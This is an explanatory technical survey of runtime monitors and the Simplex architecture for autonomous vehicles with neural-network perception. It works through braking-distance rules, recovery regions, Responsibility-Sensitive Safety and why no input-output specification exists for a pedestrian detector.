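# Runtime monitors for learned perception when no input-output specification exists

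## What a runtime monitor does and what a perception module computes

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks another component during operation and raises an alarm or triggers safer behaviour when that component breaks a stated rule. Engineers have built such monitors for drones, robot arms and self-driving cars. They work well when someone can write the rule and the monitor can read the quantities in it. Neural networks that turn camera images or LiDAR scans (distance measurements made with laser pulses) into lists of objects meet neither condition. Nobody can write a rule that picks out the correct list for every input, and during the drive there is no correct list to compare with. Engineers therefore have to check something else, and which failures they catch depends on what they check.

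### From the camera to the brakes

A car is driving down a city street at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The car's camera produces an image, which is a grid of pixel values. The perception module, which contains a trained neural network, turns these values into statements about the world, such as that a pedestrian is in a certain part of the image and a certain number of metres away. The controller uses these statements to choose steering and braking. The car moves, the camera takes another image, and the process repeats, perhaps ten times a second.

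Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe a typical perception module, which cleans up the image, runs the network, and then tidies the result. For instance, if the network has drawn several overlapping boxes around one person, the last step keeps the box with the highest score and drops the rest.

The state is the set of quantities that describe the situation at one instant, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's position. Their actual values are the ground truth. Some are easy to measure; a wheel sensor, for example, gives the speed almost directly. But the controller receives the pedestrian's position only as an estimate that the perception module computes.

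### What a conventional monitor reads

A specification is a rule that a machine can check. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines runtime verification as generating a monitor from a formally stated correctness property and using it to check whether events in the running system satisfy or violate that property.

*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a tool that does this for signals that vary over time. The paper's opening example is the formula G(f(t) ≤ 1.1), where G means "at all times" and f(t) is the measured behaviour of a system under a standard feedback controller. The tool returns a verdict and a margin, which for this formula is the smallest value of 1.1 − f(t) during the run. The margin is +0.048 for a run that stays below the limit and −0.198 for one that overshoots it.

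A rule for the pedestrian can have the same shape. A car at speed v that needs τ seconds to react, and then brakes at b metres per second squared, travels vτ + v²/(2b) before it stops. The rule is that the distance d to the pedestrian must always exceed this. At 50 km/h, with half a second to react and braking of 7 m/s², the stopping distance is about 20.7 metres. With the pedestrian 30 metres away the margin is +9.3 metres and the monitor stays silent. At 20 metres the margin is −0.7 and the monitor raises an alarm. (A working monitor would leave itself some room and act earlier.)

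When the monitor raises an alarm, the system switches to a simpler behaviour called the fallback. This may be braking to a stop, handing over to a human driver, or, in the Simplex architecture, passing control to a simpler, verified controller.

Some rules concern the future, so a monitor must wait to evaluate them. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the example of a request that a system must grant within five time steps. At the moment of the request, nobody can tell whether the system will comply, so their tool postpones the evaluation until the five steps are over. Engineers can plan for this delay. But the method assumes that the monitor can read the variables in the formula.

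### The missing ground truth

In the braking rule, v is no trouble. The difficulty is d.

Sometimes a simple sensor supplies the information a safety rule requires. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Its designers can write a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses. The rule can use the laser reading directly. This is harder for a car in traffic. In their example of an emergency braking system, the car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal cannot tell the two apart. A car that stopped for every sensed object would be of little use. Camera pixels contain the information needed to distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, but no threshold on raw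 pixel values will extract it.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a "fundamental mismatch" between the monitor's formulas, which range over quantities such as position and velocity, and the perception networks, which work on learned numerical representations that have no such labels. To evaluate even "the robot is near the obstacle", engineers must therefore give the monitor its own perception module, such as a classifier or detector, which can itself be brittle and poorly calibrated.

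Suppose the engineers skip the extra module and let the monitor read d from the perception module it is supposed to check. The pedestrian is 20 metres away, but the module reports 30. The monitor computes a margin of +9.3 metres and raises no alarm, although the true margin is −0.7 metres. The formula and arithmetic are correct, but the distance is wrong. If the module misses the pedestrian, there is no d to compare, and the rule holds vacuously, just as a rule about granting requests holds when no request arrives.

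Safety can depend heavily on the perception module's estimate of the state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports 54 scenarios in the driving simulator Carla, which can supply the true state. Each scenario was run first with the true state and then with a learned perception module. All 54 ended safely with the true state, but only 9 did with the learned module. In the other 45, the car ended in an unsafe state, for example by hitting the vehicle in front or steering out of its lane. Researchers chose these scenarios, so 45 out of 54 is not an estimate of how often perception fails on real roads. But the controllers were adequate in all 54, and a monitor that checked only their decisions against the reported state would have been working from the wrong state.

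Companies store recordings from their vehicles on real roads, and people label them later, if at all, to provide ground truth. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) places monitoring in the deployment phase, when the robot is operating and no such labels exist.

### Four wrong outputs and one strange input

Cheng and colleagues list four ways in which the output of an object detector can be wrong for a single image:

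1. The detector misses an object. The pedestrian is there, the detector reports nothing, and the controller holds its speed.
2. The detector reports a ghost object, and the car brakes for nobody.
3. The class is wrong. The detector reports the pedestrian as a car, and the controller may then plan for the wrong kind of movement.
4. The size is wrong, so that the reported box is too big or too small.

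A box of the wrong size can cause a large error in distance, though it may look like the mildest of these faults, partly because of how researchers score detectors. They divide the area shared by the reported box and the human-drawn box by the total area the two cover. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives 0.5 as a common threshold, above which a detection counts as correct. If the reported box has the right width but covers only two thirds of the pedestrian's height, the overlap is 0.67 and the detection passes. But apparent height is inversely proportional to distance, so a module that infers distance from the height of the box will place a person 20 metres away at 30 metres, which is the error that kept the braking monitor silent.

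Missed objects are harder to notice than ghosts. *Failing to Learn* (2017) pointed out that test drivers easily flag a ghost because the car stops or swerves for it, while a missed object often has no visible effect on the car's behaviour. Missed objects also far outnumbered ghosts in the detectors of that time. This imbalance persists. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Oksuz and colleagues in which most errors were missed objects when a detector was trained on one driving data set and tested on another.

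Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data on which the network was trained. Cheng and colleagues give the example of random noise where the network expects a highway scene. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unusual inputs are harmless and that some ordinary ones produce dangerous outputs.

### The monitor's own errors

The monitor can also be wrong, either by intervening when the system was safe (a false alarm) or by raising no alarm when the perception output is dangerously wrong (a missed failure). Much of the literature uses "false negative" both for an object that the detector misses and for a failure that the monitor misses, which can cause confusion. If the detector misses the pedestrian, there is a missed object, but there is a missed failure only if the monitor also raises no alarm.

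Only some perception errors are dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues contrast a missed pedestrian on the road with a tree that the detector mistakes for a street lamp, which may not change the car's behaviour. They also cite work by Dreossi and colleagues, who found that an obstacle detector's errors threaten safety only at certain speeds and distances. Yet most published tests of monitors use stored images and count how many wrong predictions the monitor rejects and how many right ones it rejects by mistake. Those rates are useful, but they don't measure how often errors are dangerous.

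A monitor that raises an alarm at every image misses no failures, but the car can never drive. The monitor must also let the car operate, a requirement engineers call availability. One common benchmark figure sets the alarm threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs. At ten images a second, rejecting the other 5% still causes one false alarm every two seconds on average, if each image counts separately.

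A designer can require several suspicious images in a row before the monitor acts, but the car travels further in the meantime. At 50 km/h and ten images a second, it covers about 1.4 metres between images, so waiting for five of them uses up 7 metres of road. Cheng and colleagues use the same image rate to argue that an alarm may come too late for even full braking to avoid a collision.

False alarms can cause harm because the fallback is not always safe. Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking may be dangerous on a highway, and that handing control to a human can be hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction. A simple backup controller would be better, but it is hard to design one that perceives its surroundings without machine learning.

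### What the detector learns, and for which conditions

A detector learns what a pedestrian looks like from labelled examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Annotators draw boxes around the people, cars and bicycles in a large collection of recorded images and label what each box contains. A training program feeds an image to the network, measures how far the output is from the annotators' boxes, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times over all the training images. Developers hold back some labelled images as a validation set for tuning and a test set for the final measurement. After training and tuning, the weights stay fixed.

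The test result is an average over images from the same source as the training images. Rahman and colleagues see this as the core of the problem, because a robot at work meets conditions that the collection did not contain, and the test score does not carry over to them. Most networks also rest on a closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the known categories. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road. A network whose training categories do not include dogs cannot classify it correctly. The human annotations that serve as ground truth in such tests can also be wrong or uncertain, which *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) examines.

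Engineers limit the problem by restricting the car to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from the industry standard SAE J3016 and includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as road and traffic features. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle confined to a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another example is a driving feature for low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings. Guidance from the University of York calls for the vehicle to detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state.

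A clock and a speedometer can check the time of day and speed limits in a car's operational design domain, but checking whether the lane markings are good requires perception. The documented domain also differs from the one the network learned. Cheng and colleagues observe that developers often formalise the domain incompletely, which leaves the collected data set as its only full expression. Even when a car is inside its domain, its perception module can miss a pedestrian.

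### Why the confidence score is no check

Detectors attach a confidence score to each object they report, but a monitor that relies on low scores to raise an alarm may miss errors. In many networks the score comes from the softmax function, which takes one raw number per class, raises e to the power of each, and divides by the sum. Raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, car and bicycle become about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Raw numbers of −6, −9 and −10 give the same scores, because only the differences between them affect the result. The scores add up to one (apart from rounding) whatever the image contains. Ferreira and colleagues describe softmax as merely a normalisation technique that often yields overconfident predictions.

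Developers can correct the scores against labelled data. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated when its scores match the actual frequency of correct predictions, so that about 80% of the detections with score 0.8 are right. The other 20% or so are still wrong, and the score cannot be used to identify them. Calibration also often fails when conditions change, leaving scores too high or too low. Even when scores remain calibrated, they may not help much. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues on foggy street images, in which recalibration improved the scores but fog still degraded the detector's placement of objects.

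A missed pedestrian poses a more basic problem, because an object that the detector does not report has no score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors also give no probability that a region is unoccupied, so there is nothing to recalibrate. Some designs, such as the widely used Faster R-CNN, do compute a probability of "background", but only for candidate boxes that the network has already proposed.

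Lowering the cut-off below which the software discards weak detections would recover some missed objects but also add false detections. It would also affect some objects more than others. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) studies detectors that search for objects named in free text. It finds that recovering half of the small objects takes a cut-off 3.7 times lower than recovering half of the large ones, so the score in these detectors partly measures size. If driving detectors behave similarly, which seems likely, the cut-off removes distant pedestrians first.

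The same weights compute the box and the score from the same pixels, so whatever corrupts one can corrupt the other. Engineers therefore use indirect checks, which Cheng and colleagues group into redundancy, domain knowledge, consistency over time and inspection of the network's internal decision process. Other researchers require the perception module to provide evidence for its output, set alarm thresholds from labelled examples, or derive the permissible error from how much the controller can tolerate.

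## How the Simplex architecture guards a controller, and where it relies on perception

The Simplex architecture lets a system use an unverified controller as long as a simpler, verified controller could still recover the system. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described it in a well-known 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation from Sha's department, summarises the design as a switch between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, it was first used to try out new controllers on critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running.

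Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has verified bubble sort, which is slow, but cannot verify a much faster program. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The wrapper then checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the fast program overruns its time limit, bubble sort sorts the items instead. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need 499,500. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a human could replace the fast program.

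Unlike the output of a sorting program, a steering command often can't be checked for correctness. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the system would still be recoverable after the command takes effect, and accepts the command if it would.

### The recovery region and the switch

A Simplex system has a complex controller that normally drives, a verified backup controller, and a monitor with a rule for switching between them. The switching rule is the difficult part. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in the safe region in the simple sense that it has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. A monitor that waited for a violation before switching would therefore act too late to prevent the crash.

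The monitor therefore works with a smaller set of states, the recovery region, from which the verified controller can still keep the system safe. With half a second's delay and braking of 6 m/s², the stopping distance from the earlier braking rule is 0.5v + v²/12 metres. The recovery region contains every combination of speed and gap to a stationary obstacle in which the gap is at least that long. At 10 m/s the car needs 13.3 metres. At 20 m/s it needs 10 metres for the delay and 33.3 for the braking, or 43.3 in all. The switching rule is to brake when the gap falls to this figure. (A monitor that checks ten times a second should add another 2 metres for the distance the car covers between checks, which the figures below leave out.)

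The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it hands control back as soon as the car re-enters the recovery region, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out machinery and alarms passengers. Some systems therefore keep the verified controller running until the car is well inside the region, or until a human resets the system.

Sha's group demonstrated the design with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's lecture slides on Sha's article, describes how anyone could submit control software over the web, even if it had bugs. When performance deteriorated, the verified controller took over and kept the rod from falling.

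Sha's example from industry is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and elaborate, while its secondary control laws came from the older 747 and had been in use for more than 25 years. In Sha's reading, the aircraft should fly under the normal laws only where the secondary laws could keep it stable. But according to Bartley (2001), *Boeing B-777*, a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, the flight computers enter secondary mode automatically when too many failures have occurred for normal mode to continue, for instance when the aircraft loses all its air data. Secondary mode lacks some functions, such as protection against stalls and excessive speed, but the aircraft can fly in it for a long time. The 777 is only a partial example of Simplex because, although it keeps a simpler set of laws in reserve, the switch Bartley describes is triggered by equipment failures and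 not by the aircraft nearing the edge of a recovery region.

### How engineers compute the boundary

For a car on a straight road, the boundary can be calculated with school physics, but most systems need more advanced tools. A common one is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number V that decreases while the verified controller runs. If V decreases everywhere in the region where V is at most 1, a system that starts in this region cannot leave it, because leaving would require V to increase.

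Hobbs and colleagues work through a small case, a weight on a damped spring with position x₁ and velocity x₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. Under the verified controller, the position changes at the rate x₂ and the velocity at the rate −x₁ − x₂. Their function is

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

The derivative of V along the motion is −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The curve V = 1 is an ellipse that fits inside the limits, so it can serve as the switching boundary. At position 0.5 and velocity 0.5, V is 0.625 and the complex controller may continue. At position 0.8 and velocity 0.8, V is 1.6. The position and velocity are both still within their limits, but the weight is moving outwards so fast that its position would overshoot to about 1.02 even under the verified controller.

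With more variables, a computer searches for an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional counterpart of the ellipse. V then has the form xᵀPx, where x is the list of state variables and P is a matrix of coefficients. If the matrix A describes the motion under the verified controller, V falls at every state except zero when AᵀP + PA is negative definite, meaning that xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x is negative for every nonzero x. Engineers call such conditions linear matrix inequalities. Standard software can solve them and find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the limits.

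Nesti and colleagues used an ellipsoid to guard a 769-parameter neural network that balances a rod on a rotating arm. The state x consists of two angles and their rates of change. Every two milliseconds, the monitor checks whether x is still inside the ellipsoid, where xᵀPx is below 1. If it isn't, a conventional controller takes over until xᵀPx drops below 0.1. Computing xᵀPx takes less than 0.4 microseconds. When the team pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the conventional controller in time.

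The guarantee had a gap because a single bad command could carry the rod across the boundary and beyond recovery between two checks. To prevent this, the monitor should check the predicted next state. The team left this out because time and computing resources were tight, and because their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recovery region. The omission was reasonable, and the problem never occurred in their experiments, but this doesn't prove that it couldn't occur.

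Ellipsoids are often too conservative, and they can be hard to find for complicated systems. The monitor can instead look ahead during operation. Before it lets a command through, it predicts the state the command would lead to and simulates the verified controller from there. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill, the monitor lets the command through.

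The F-16 fighter carries a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The untrusted controller is the human pilot, and the recovery manoeuvre is always to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. The computer projects the path of this manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when the path would come too close to the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system pulled it out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

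The accuracy of a single simulated path depends on its starting point and its model. Reachability analysis instead computes a set that contains every state the system could reach from a range of starting points, under a range of disturbances. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a one-tenth-scale racing car. The monitor computes where the car could go under the complex controller's command and where an opponent could go if it kept its speed and direction. If the car's set touches the opponent's set or an obstacle, the safety controller takes over. The starting range can include sensor uncertainty, which makes the method attractive for vehicles, but someone still has to specify how large that uncertainty can get.

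### Control envelopes and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A monitor can also restrict the complex controller without replacing it. The controller may choose any command in the control envelope, which is the set of commands that are provably safe in a given state.

Consider the car at 20 m/s again. Suppose that it accelerates at a, and that this acceleration continues for the half second before the brakes act. The car then needs

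20 × 0.5 + a × 0.5²/2 + (20 + 0.5a)²/12

metres to stop. With a gap of 48.9 metres, it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At 45 metres the limit is about 0.9, and at 43.3 metres the car may only hold its speed. With a smaller gap it should already be braking.

A formula like this is easy to get slightly wrong, and a theorem prover can check it. KeYmaera, developed by André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University, is a prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. An engineer describes the car's physics and a controller that may pick any acceleration within the envelope, then uses KeYmaera to prove that no sequence of such choices ends in a collision. The proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope, including a neural network. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and Platzer published in 2014, turns the proved model into checks for the running system.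 One checks that each command lies in the envelope. Another checks that the measured motion fits the model, and would fail if ice reduced the car's braking to 3 m/s².

If a desired command falls outside the envelope, the monitor can switch to a fallback or substitute the closest command inside the envelope. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that find this closest command by solving a small optimisation problem at each step. This gives a smoother ride than a monitor that can only brake hard.

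Responsibility-Sensitive Safety applies similar reasoning to traffic. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in 2017. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front. The rule assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at a moderate, guaranteed rate. The minimum distance is

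vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's highest acceleration, b is its guaranteed braking and B is the front car's hardest braking. When the front car is stationary, the last term vanishes and the formula is the same as the one for the control envelope.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 6 and B = 8. The minimum distance is 48.9 − 25 = 23.9 metres. If the cars are closer than this, the rear car must brake. The rule can therefore work as a monitor for a planner of any complexity. But it depends on a second perceived quantity, the front car's speed. If the front car is travelling at 18 m/s and the perception module reports 20, the calculated minimum is 4.75 metres too short.

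Using a monitor that can override a controller is called runtime assurance, and the ASTM F3269 standard covers its use in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe the first version of the standard as based on Simplex, while the second also allows filters that adjust commands. The standard's architecture can include several recovery functions side by side, for example separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Two of them may trigger at the same time, and how best to design for that is still a research question.

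### Why these monitors work

In each of these designs, a few numbers describe everything relevant to the rule. The braking rule uses two and the pendulum four. Hobbs and colleagues note that the methods for finding safe regions do not generally scale to complex systems with many variables, and a camera image contains perhaps a million pixel values.

Engineers can also write down how those numbers change. A car's speed and braking determine its stopping distance, whichever controller chose the speed. Where no precise model exists, as in some chemical plants, Foo notes that engineers may have to establish the recovery region by experiment.

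Finally, checking a command is much easier than finding a good one. A planner on a busy road has to weigh comfort, traffic rules and the intentions of other drivers, whereas the monitor evaluates one inequality, so a small team can verify it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when the controller changes.

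None of this makes the measured state correct. The proofs start from a given gap and speed.

### When the reported distance is wrong

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the true gap to a stationary obstacle is 41 metres. The car needs a gap of 43.3 metres, so the verified controller should already have control. But the perception module reports 45 metres, which is more than 43.3, so the monitor does not intervene. The envelope above would even allow the complex controller to accelerate a little at the reported gap.

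If the 4-metre error persists, the monitor raises the alarm when the reported gap reaches 43.3 metres and the true gap is 39.3. The brakes act half a second later, with 29.3 metres left, and the car hits the obstacle at 6.9 m/s, or about 25 km/h.

If engineers can prove that the module never overestimates the gap by more than 4 metres, they can fix this by raising the switching threshold from 43.3 to 47.3 metres. When the reported gap falls to 47.3 metres, the true gap is at least 43.3, and the car stops in time. The change reduces availability slightly, because the car brakes 4 metres too early whenever the reading is correct. At this speed that is a fifth of a second, which seems acceptable, but larger error bounds would reduce availability further. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

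The proof holds only if errors above 4 metres are impossible under stated conditions, but a test set can show only that they are rare. The undersized box in the earlier example put a pedestrian 10 metres too far away, which exceeds the bound by 6 metres. Perception contracts are an attempt to supply such bounds by deriving the permissible error from what the controller can tolerate.

A missed object is worse, because it leaves the monitor with no distance to compare. If the software treats an empty road as an infinite gap, the error is infinite and no finite margin can cover it, so the proof gives no protection against missed objects. Engineers could instead treat an empty road as a gap equal to the detector's range, say 100 metres, but the margin would then also have to be 100 metres to cover a missed object at any distance. That would raise the threshold to 143.3 metres, which is more than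 the module can ever report, so the car could never drive at this speed.

A system's trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for its safety argument to hold. Simplex removes the complex controller from the trusted base. The monitor, the verified controller, the brakes and the physical model remain in it, and so does whatever supplies the state. In a car that relies on a neural network to find obstacles, the trusted base therefore includes the network, which is probably the hardest part to verify.

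Aircraft systems depend on their sensors in the same way, though the sensors are simpler. Bartley gives the example of a radio altimeter that indicates 500 feet when the aircraft is at 200. The 777 has three of these altimeters and uses the middle reading, so one wrong altimeter does no harm. The F-16 system gets the shape of the ground from stored elevation data, so it does not have to recognise a mountain in an image. Neither remedy transfers easily to pedestrians, because no stored map shows where they are and three copies of the same network would make the same mistake on the same image. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend checking that incoming data lie in a reasonable range, but that check would accept either 41 or 45 metres, so it would not catch an error that small.

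### Simplex around learned components

Recent projects put Simplex around neural networks, and whether they cover perception errors depends on where the trigger gets its information.

The pendulum is the easy case because position encoders measure its two angles directly, without learned perception. The monitor also switches when the network's commands stop arriving on time, which matters because neural networks often run on hardware and operating systems with unpredictable delays. Nesti and colleagues run the network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one chip, so that a crash or cyber-attack on the network's side does not affect the monitor. Sha had listed such protection and timely execution of the verified part among the conditions for Simplex to work.

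Their second system, a small rover, is closer to a car. It drives down a corridor with obstacles, and its network receives camera images and LiDAR distances. The monitor divides the space around the rover into safety zones using only the LiDAR data, which conventional software reduces to three distances. Network errors on camera images don't change these distances, so the monitor protects against some perception errors. But this works because the rover, like the factory robot with its laser, can treat everything it senses as an obstacle. Nesti and colleagues mention monitors that estimate the network's uncertainty or detect unfamiliar inputs, but leave them to future work.

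Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a Simplex monitor for simulated highway driving. They defined driving as safe while the distance to a collision, the time to a collision and the margin to the road's edge all exceed set minimums. They introduced faults into the high-level commands, for instance by making the car skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. The Simplex monitor detected none of these faults over 108 runs, and the car completed its mission 44% of the time, the same as without a monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised the completion rate to 73%.

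The comparison is a little unfair to Simplex, which had no rule about checkpoints. It still shows how narrow the protection is, because a monitor enforces only the property in its rule. The experiment put no faults into the sensors or the perception module, so it doesn't show what happens when the distances are wrong.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, puts the switch around the perception network itself. The design is based on ASTM F3269 and is applied to an aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator. The network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The monitor can switch to a fallback such as dead reckoning, which estimates position from past motion, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

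One rule limits the reported distance from the centre line. Another raises an alarm if a large heading error persists for more than ten seconds. Both can catch a network that outputs extreme values, or an aircraft that the network correctly reports as off course. But suppose the aircraft is 12 metres from the centre line and the network steadily reports 2 metres. The output satisfies the distance rule, and the aircraft continues towards the edge. To protect against this kind of error, the monitor would need independent data, such as readings from redundant sensors, which the design allows it to receive.

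The most ambitious proposal is a research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026). It proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that contain foundation models (large networks trained on broad data), and it uses "controller" for the whole chain from perception to planning. The monitor would switch when safety conditions fail, uncertainty grows too large, or the assumptions behind a component no longer hold.

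The monitor would evaluate those conditions by reading an explicit description of the objects in the scene and the relations between them, which learned perception produces. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the description, and they ask perception components to report "unknown" when they cannot support an answer. That would help with a blurred figure at the roadside, but not with a pedestrian the network missed without any sign of doubt. They also warn that calibrating a threshold on test data does not make it a formal guarantee, a warning that also applies to the 4-metre bound above.

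Perception Simplex, which adds a simpler detector to check for missed obstacles, starts from this weakness.

### A better controller can make the monitor less effective

Engineers can replace the complex controller without repeating the proof, but only if the monitor's rule covers every state and the monitor receives correct information. A monitor that misses some hazards does not meet these conditions. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested what happens to such a monitor as the controller learns.

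Researchers trained a neural network to drive in the simulator Carla and saved five versions of it during training. A separate monitor used LiDAR and conventional software to find objects ahead, estimate their relative speed and trigger emergency braking. Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, usually until it crashed. The researchers then replayed each drive with the monitor active and measured the fraction of crashes it prevented, which they call the monitor's coverage.

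The clearest comparison is between the second and fifth versions. With twice the default number of vehicles on the road and no monitor, the second crashed 0.69 times per kilometre and the fifth 0.51 times, so the additional training had made the driver safer. But the monitor prevented 75% of the second version's crashes and only 60% of the fifth's. With the monitor active, the crash rates were 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.17 and 0.51 × 0.40 = 0.20 per kilometre, so the fifth version crashed more often than the second. The monitored fifth version also did worse in the other three traffic conditions, though in the default one the difference was only about 4%.

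The monitor did not change. As the network improved, it learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so the remaining crashes were more often of a kind that the monitor could not prevent.

A company that measures its monitor's coverage once and multiplies it by each new controller's separately measured crash rate may therefore underestimate crashes. With the second version's coverage, this method would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version, averaged over the traffic conditions, but the actual figure was 0.174.

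The cars in the experiment drove very badly, and the results don't show how common the effect is in real vehicles. The replay also let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, which gave it an advantage because its false alarms could not cause accidents. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur. They conclude that whenever developers retrain the learned component, they must test it again together with its monitor.

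## Trying to write a specification for a pedestrian detector

An emergency braking system has a safety rule that fits on one line. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ],

which means that whenever the automated vehicle (AV) is moving, its distance to the objects around it must exceed a minimum Δ. This is a rule for the whole car. The detector supplies the distance, so engineers would also like a rule for the detector, one that a machine can check and that settles which outputs are acceptable for every camera image.

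Engineers usually start from a hazard analysis, as Ferreira and colleagues describe. It produces a safety goal in plain language, which they then restate in quantities the monitor can observe. This works for the factory robot with its laser, but a camera measures brightness and colour, which don't appear in any safety goal. Engineers can still attempt the translation in several ways, which fail at different points.

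### Pixels and definitions

The simplest specification would be a table of the right answer for every possible image. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) calculate that a camera with 1000 × 600 pixels can produce 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different colour images. That number has about 4.3 million digits, so nobody can fill in the table.

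A general rule over pixel values would be shorter, but pixel values are poorly suited to expressing it. When a pedestrian takes a step or the sun goes behind a cloud, thousands of values change while the right answer stays the same. A dark coat and a dark lamp post can also have almost the same values, even though the detector should treat them differently.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives one sufficient and one necessary condition for being a pedestrian. The sufficient condition is having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, and standing up. Anything that meets this condition is very probably a pedestrian, but it leaves out a person in a wheelchair and someone whose head is hidden behind a sign. The necessary condition is being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, which excludes buses but not dustbins.

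Salay and Czarnecki then write the sufficient condition in formal logic, with symbols for legs, arms, torso and head. The formula is exact, but to evaluate it on an image, a program must first find the legs, and nobody can define "leg" in terms of pixels either. They call this the grounding problem. One way to reduce it is to describe the body as a flexible arrangement of parts that software can fit to an image. Such models have detected pedestrians with some success, but their developers still trained them partly on examples.

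### Human labels and robustness

One could instead define the correct output as whatever a careful person would draw on the image, so that f(x) = f\*(x) for every image x, where f is the detector and f\* is the human labeller. This definition covers every image and is probably close to what people mean by "correct", but no machine can compute f\*. Its values exist only for images that somebody has already labelled, and a person who labelled ten images a second from a moving car would be doing the detector's job.

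Robustness conditions avoid the need for a label by comparing the network with itself. They became popular after researchers found that changes too small for people to notice can flip a network's answer. Seshia and colleagues write the condition for a single image x as

[μ(δ) < β and δ ∈ Δ] ⇒ f(x + δ) ∉ T(x).

Here δ is a change to the pixels, μ(δ) is its size, and β is the largest size considered. Δ is now the set of allowed changes, and T(x) is the set of answers that the network must not give. If the right answer is known, T(x) contains all the wrong ones. Without a label, T(x) can only be defined as the set of answers that differ from the network's own answer for x.

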